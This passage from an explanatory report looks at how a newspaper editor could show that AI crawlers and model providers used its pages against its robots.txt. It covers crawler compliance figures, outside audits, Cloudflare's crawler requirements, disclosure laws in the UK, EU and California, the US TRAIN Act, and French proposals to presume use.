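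Kim and colleagues recorded no promise from Perplexity that PerplexityBot would respect robots.txt, but Liu and colleagues did. They may have consulted different pages or checked at different times. The position that Press Gazette later reported matches what Liu and colleagues recorded. Perplexity defends its exception for Perplexity-User by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for someone.

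In the Duke experiment, PerplexityBot scored only 0.202 under the full ban, so about 80% of the requests under its name went against the university's wishes. If Perplexity had promised to obey robots.txt, those requests also broke its promise, except for any made by impostors. A site owner should save a dated copy of the provider's documentation along with the log, because a provider can withdraw a promise, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT-User.

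### Outside audits

An outside auditor could check a provider's promises without publishing its logs. The auditor might choose 1,000 closed pages at random, look them up in the crawl records, and report how often the crawler fetched them. If the auditor found no violations, the true rate would probably be below 0.3% by the 3/*n* rule from the trap tests, provided the records were complete. The newspaper would learn that the crawler rarely fetches closed pages, but not whether it stayed out of the newspaper's archive, unless the auditor happened to choose a page from that archive.

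Existing audits rarely check whether an agent respected the wishes of affected parties. The Index found documentation of third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex) and no information about such testing for 23. HubSpot had a security firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results. Such a test can show that a product is hard to hack, but not whether it follows a website's robots.txt.

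Cloudflare has tried to get more specific information by making it a condition of access. In August 2026 it set four requirements for crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026). The crawler must respect a refusal of training in robots.txt. Its operator must let sites opt out of AI summaries, show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's place in ordinary search results, and show each site owner which pages it made available for training, along with figures on search results. Cloudflare blocks crawlers that don't comply from sites that refuse training.

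If the page-by-page report listed /archive/1998/flood.html, the editor would know that the company had made that article available for training. The editor could also check the report against the newspaper's own log and ask why it omitted any page the crawler had fetched while training was allowed.

PPC Land noted that no major company offered such a report when Cloudflare announced the requirement. The requirement doesn't apply to crawlers that collect only for training, and a page "made available" for training may never reach a model. The company under scrutiny supplies the figures, and Cloudflare sells the blocking service. Still, Cloudflare can put more pressure on a search company than a single newspaper can, because a blocked company would lose access to many sites at once.

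The announcement also addressed a weakness in many complaints, which is that a site's robots.txt may forbid a crawler that its firewall lets in. Cloudflare's *Say it once* (2026) warns that some crawlers treat this mismatch as a reason to disregard the site's preference. The company's new tool writes robots.txt from the same settings that control its blocking, so an editor who uses it can show that the newspaper stated and enforced the same rule.

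### Duties to disclose

Laws can require disclosure from companies that would not volunteer it. The main measures and proposals differ in whether they help the newspaper with its own case:

| Measure | Status | What the newspaper gets |
|---|---|---|
| UK conduct requirement for Google | Main duties took legal force on 3 December 2026 | Control over its own site, but no account of past use |
| EU training-content summary | Required for new general-purpose models since August 2025 | A general statement, which may name its domain |
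| EU code of practice, copyright chapter | Voluntary | A contact for complaints about its own case |
| California's AB 2013 | Took effect in January 2026 | A general statement |
| US TRAIN Act | A bill, introduced in the Senate in July 2025 | Records about its own works |

The Competition and Markets Authority imposed the UK requirement on 3 June 2026. Google began testing a way for sites to opt out of its AI answers the same day, PPC Land reports. The control covers a whole domain, so the newspaper can't withdraw only its archive until page-level controls arrive, which are due on 3 March 2027. According to Cloudflare, the regulator defined a publisher in the earlier consultation as "any party that makes content available on the web", which would include a small local newspaper. Google had described a separate opt-out as a major engineering project, while publishers objected that they could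 leave AI answers only by giving up search traffic.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models released before August 2025. The Act gives the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. In the Commission's template, providers list the names of their crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

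If a provider scraped two million domains, its summary would name 200,000 of them. If the newspaper was on that list, the editor would know that the provider had scraped the site, but not which pages it took or whether it took them after the ban. If the newspaper wasn't listed, the editor could rarely rule out scraping, because the provider might have taken less from it than from larger sites.

Publishers want lists of individual works, because they can't decide from a domain name whether to sue or what licence fee to ask for. Providers reply that such lists would reveal trade secrets about how they choose data and would be enormous for a model trained on billions of pages. The template is a compromise that favours owners of large sites.

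The EU's code of practice goes further on individual complaints. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to naming a contact for rightsholders and to handling well-supported complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. They also commit to following robots.txt when they crawl for training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused. The editor can therefore expect a signatory to deal with a specific complaint, but the code doesn't oblige the signatory to open its logs or confirm whether it used an article.

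California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material. The summary may be too general to help a particular publisher, since a developer could accurately list a source as "publicly available web pages" without showing whether that publisher's pages were included. xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. Supporters can reply that such a general summary reveals little.

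The TRAIN Act would come closest to answering the editor. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena without first suing for infringement. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works it used or records that identify them. The bill covers only training, so it wouldn't help with a page that an assistant fetched for a user or with a survey researcher's complaint about false responses. Critics worry that owners could send speculative requests to many companies at once. The good-faith requirement offers some protection, but how much depends on how strictly courts apply it.

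### Presuming use unless the provider disproves it

If a developer ignored a TRAIN Act subpoena or had no usable records, the bill would let a court presume that the developer had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would apply a presumption earlier. Courts would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work once some indication made this plausible, such as an answer that closely resembled the work.

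Suppose a chatbot closely retells the newspaper's 1998 flood article. Today the editor would normally have to prove that the provider used the article, even though the provider holds most of the evidence. Under the French proposal, the retelling might be enough to make the provider explain where the text came from. If it had kept good records, it could show, for example, that it had licensed the story from a partner of the newspaper. The rule would give providers a reason to keep careful records, because a company that bought text from a scraper without asking about its origin would struggle to explain it.

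Providers can reasonably object that proving something was not used can be much harder than proving that it was. Neither an exact-text search nor today's cryptographic proofs can settle whether something was used in a large model. A small developer could face hundreds of claims that it had no practical way to disprove, and might pay for licences it didn't need.

Whether a court demands an explanation therefore depends largely on how strong the first indication has to be. A court would have good reason to demand one if the model ranks the newspaper's published reference number above the 999 secret ones, but not if a chatbot can merely state the date of the flood. A close retelling falls in between, and a court would have to consider how many other sites carried the same details.

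A presumption of use also wouldn't show that a crawler had disobeyed the newspaper, since the provider's copy might be older than the ban. The timing affects the legal claim in the EU, where companies may generally copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right to do so. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable. The editor would still need a dated copy of robots.txt and evidence that the provider obtained the article after that date.
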